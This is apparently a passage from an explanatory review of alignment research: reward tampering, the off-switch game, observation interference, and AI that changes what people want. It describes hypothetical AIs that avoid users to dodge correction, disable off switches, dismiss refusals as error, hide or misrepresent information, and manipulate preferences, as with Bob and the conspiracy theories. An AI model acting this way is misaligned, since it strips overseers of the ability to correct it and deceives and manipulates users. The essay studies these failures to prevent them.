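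In the second case, the first AI avoided asking because it knew what answer it would get. Until somebody told it to be a doctor, the money still counted for half of 10. In the third case, it saved two steps by asking the nearer parent, but received only the penalty for walking whenever the parents disagreed.

The researchers proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is nearly true, because every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average results, if we allow a large enough set of possible environments. They also proved that an AI with an unriggable process never takes a course that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some reassignment of the reward functions would make the AI take such a course.

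Their remedy is to base the AI's goal on something it cannot affect. If we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward function someone would have written had we never switched it on, nothing it writes is evidence of what that function would have been. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the AI is running is almost certainly riggable, so developers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Gorman and Armstrong assume that developers cannot do this, because developers discover normative assumptions by trial and error.

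### What uninfluenceable learning must know about people

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of building an uninfluenceable learner. One of them, the direct learner, treats everything users tell it as evidence about the reward function they intend. It needs a formula for how likely people are to say each thing, given what they want. Nobody observes the intended function, so the AI cannot learn this formula from its data, and the designers have to supply it. The formula is a normative assumption, like the Boltzmann formula, and if it is wrong, the AI may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

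A counterfactual learner, like the one with the envelope, predicts what users would have told it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. It can in principle learn this from data, without a theory of which actions are mistakes. But it needs an excellent model of what people would do, and Gorman and Armstrong consider that knowledge a source of power. It can also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made in the imagined world. For instance, if a shopping assistant's harmless policy is to do nothing, the shopper in the imagined world never receives a weekly delivery of chocolate and so never complains about it. The assistant could then disregard the real shopper's complaints.

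Neither method removes an AI's incentive to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate its user. They also describe a simpler design that needs no model of people, in which the AI plans as if its present reward function will never change. In their example, an AI is supposed to collect diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the AI passes by. An AI that foresees the correction and judges it by its present goal avoids the user and collects rocks. An AI that ignores future changes has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

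The simpler design cannot prepare for a correction it has not yet received. The researchers therefore suggest combining the two, so that an AI learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change its rules for learning. Developers could then revise those rules without giving the AI a reason to stop them, so less would depend on settling everything in advance. The proof for the simpler design assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the AI's actions. A real AI might break this assumption by changing its reward function to convince people that it will cooperate.

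### Why uncertainty can make an AI defer

Uninfluenceable learning removes a reason for an AI to resist correction, while an assistance game is meant to give the AI a reason to accept it. In the game, the person and the AI share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the AI has to learn it from what the person does. If this works, an AI can behave acceptably before it knows what people want, contrary to the first premise of Gorman and Armstrong's argument.

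*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. An AI is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0 to the person, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI could book an expensive hotel for someone. The AI thinks the hotel's value to the traveller is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks first, the traveller will accept with a probability of 60 per cent, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and otherwise refuse. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without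 asking. The gain comes from avoiding the 40 per cent of cases in which the hotel would be worth −20 on average.

In general, the advantage of asking over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

For the hotel, this is the smaller of 18 and 8. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident. For example, if it thinks any value between −10 and 90 is equally likely, it is 90 per cent sure that the traveller wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40, but asking is worth slightly more, at 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

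The advantage shrinks as the AI learns, and disappears once the AI is certain. That does no harm if the AI is right, but an assistant certain that regular purchases reveal what people want would expect no benefit from asking about the chocolate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the person's decision is the AI's only source of information. If the AI had another source, such as years of receipts, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself.

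### When people give the wrong answer

The calculation so far assumes that the traveller always accepts good hotels and refuses bad ones. If the AI is certain that a hotel is worth 40, and the traveller mistakenly refuses good hotels one time in twenty, asking is worth only 38. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

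Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × P(C)

Here s is how sharply, on average, the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The AI therefore defers only if it is unsure enough and the person's decisions are closely enough related to what is good for them.

Developers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. In the researchers' simulations, making an AI more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually made it less valuable, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

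Neth shows how few errors it takes to remove the incentive. Suppose that the traveller's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the AI misheard it or because travellers deceive themselves. For the AI that is 90 per cent sure, asking is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, so the AI books the hotel without asking. The AI in the first example was less sure. For that AI, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, which stays above the 10 points from booking until ε reaches about 31 per cent. So whether an AI defers depends on its starting beliefs. Neth points out that assistance games were supposed to save developers from writing down the right reward function, but developers may find the right starting beliefs just as hard to write down.

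The confident AI would still be willing to hear the traveller's answer, but it wouldn't act on a refusal because it would attribute the refusal to error. Neth also describes AIs that might not even want the answer. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an AI that followed one could avoid evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An AI could also avoid new evidence because it doubts that it will interpret it correctly. Such doubts would be reasonable, since exact updating is often too hard to compute.

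Neth accepts that an AI with sensible starting beliefs is right to overrule people who are probably mistaken. But we would not want an AI with strange starting beliefs to turn the sky permanently orange because it attributed our objections to confusion. The argument shows that deference is not guaranteed, but it does not show how often deference would fail. Still, 1.2 per cent is a low threshold. In the survey of retirement savers, most of those who planned to raise their contributions had not done so four months later. An AI that learns about such gaps between what people say and what they do has grounds for a higher ε, so teaching it about human mistakes can weaken its reason to accept correction. This further supports Gorman and Armstrong's advice to tell an AI about preferences and not biases.

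Later work has mostly confirmed that the original result is fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist being switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also allows the AI to cause its own shutdown, and looks for designs that neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

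Researchers have made more progress in computing good strategies. Most earlier work on assistance games allowed for about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the AI's uncertainty, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for people and AIs that interact repeatedly. These methods don't help if the AI's basic model of the person is wrong. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an AI in an assistance game can doubt which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one. Such an AI would keep looking for Karl's exchange rate between years of life and evenings with his friends, even if he has none.

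### When a helpful AI hides information

In the off-switch game, the person can see what the AI proposes, but users of real assistants often see only a summary of what the AI has found or done. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an AI that fully shares a person's goals would ever keep information from them. They define an action as interfering with observation if another action would have had the same effects on the world but given the person strictly more information. They find three reasons why such an AI might interfere for the person's own good.

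The AI may be able to pass on what it knows only by hiding information from the user. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. If the assistant can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list.

An assistant can also learn what a user wants by hiding information from them. Suppose another user has to choose between two computers, and cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors but only a little about who made its main processor. Neither computer is built for graphics processors, so if the assistant describes them honestly, the user's choice will reveal only the weak preference. If the assistant makes one of them look as if it is built for graphics processors, the choice will reveal the strong preference, which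 the assistant can use when it schedules the user's later jobs.

Finally, people may choose better with less information. Suppose a user must pick one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. From a short summary, the user learns only which is better, so they compare an average of 4 with 0. From the full manual, they also learn by how much. If the user follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they pick the better setting 98.2 per cent of the time with the summary, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it 73.1 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9 per cent when it is 7, for a slightly lower average of (0.73 + 6.99) / 2 = 3.86.

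The first two reasons disappear if the AI and the user can tell each other everything and the user acts on it optimally. In practice, messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them. The third reason can remain even when neither side has private information. The user also benefits from knowing the AI's rule for hiding things. For example, a user who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI's policy as a whole, once the user knows it, withholds nothing.

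They also simulated a choice among five products. The user saw one of each product's two qualities, and the AI saw the other quality for some products and could hide any product. When the AI knew nothing that the user didn't, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding them. If the user chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the user.

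An AI that underestimated a careful user would do the same, and the user would never see the four products. Predicting people therefore gives an AI power over them even when it shares their goals, and if its model of them is wrong, it can use that power against their interests. This also makes inspection harder, because developers who catch an AI hiding an error message can't conclude from that alone that it has bad aims.

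### When the AI can change what people want

All these methods treat what a person wants as a fixed fact for the AI to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, how the person currently judges things is part of the situation, and the AI's actions can change it.

Bob, for instance, doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, and scores being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him. The researchers prove for a simple class of cases that such an AI will always have a reason to change people if it plans far enough ahead and the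 changed person is easier to please.

The AI in this example already knows both of Bob's ways of judging and exactly how one turns into the other, but that doesn't settle what it should do. If the same numbers described exercise that Bob hated until it became a habit, we might want the AI to persist. So even an AI that knows everything about a person's wants may not know which of them to serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a flaw in each.

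| Whose judgement the AI serves | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please; recommenders trained on engagement come close to this |
| The person's at the end | It ignores every earlier objection; training on human feedback resembles this |
| The person's at the start | It can hold people to views that they would have outgrown |
| The ones the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people to improve their judgement beyond that |
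| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how these judgements develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | It favours clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
| One judgement that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, each compared with the AI doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

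Serving someone's original wishes can change the person for the worse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

The fourth and fifth rules also need a prediction of how people would have changed without the AI. If that prediction is wrong, the AI may treat its own influence as natural development, or a person's natural development as something to prevent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this kind of analysis from one user to whole populations, whose values also change through generational turnover and cultural drift.

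### Acting only when every candidate agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table as a cautious way to act when people's judgements conflict. An AI may follow a policy only if

expected score of the policy under R ≥ expected score of doing nothing under R

for every reward function R that the person has or could come to have. Among the permitted policies, the AI then picks one that cannot be improved by one standard without doing worse by another.

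This would prevent the manipulation that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, in which an AI gives a shopper a craving for gadgets because the craving is easy to satisfy. By the shopper's old standard, the craving lowers the score from 5 to 4, so the cautious rule forbids it. The rule would still let the AI cancel a subscription the shopper had forgotten, if that raised the score to 6 by both standards.

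Developers could use the same rule when an AI can't tell which of several reward functions a person has. This would weaken the argument that power comes first, because the AI could do some good without working out which candidate was right. But somebody has to choose the candidates. Behaviour alone never rules out the exact opposite of a person's reward function, and if the list contains both R and −R, any gain under one is a loss under the other. The AI could then do only things that made no difference to either. If the list omits a candidate, the AI might do serious harm by a standard it never checked. Developers therefore need normative assumptions to keep absurd candidates off the list, and good knowledge of people to make sure no real one is missing.

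Even a sensible list may rule out every action. Bob's two ways of judging disagree so completely that the rule permits only inaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from such cases that robustness makes alignment trivial unless we also decide which changes in people's preferences are acceptable. The rule is more useful where people's possible judgements mostly agree, as they might about a tutor who teaches someone to read.

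"Doing nothing" can also be difficult to define. A recommender has to show something, so its designers would have to pick a default feed to compare its choices with. If the default were the feed that kept people watching longest, the recommender could pass the test while serving them badly.
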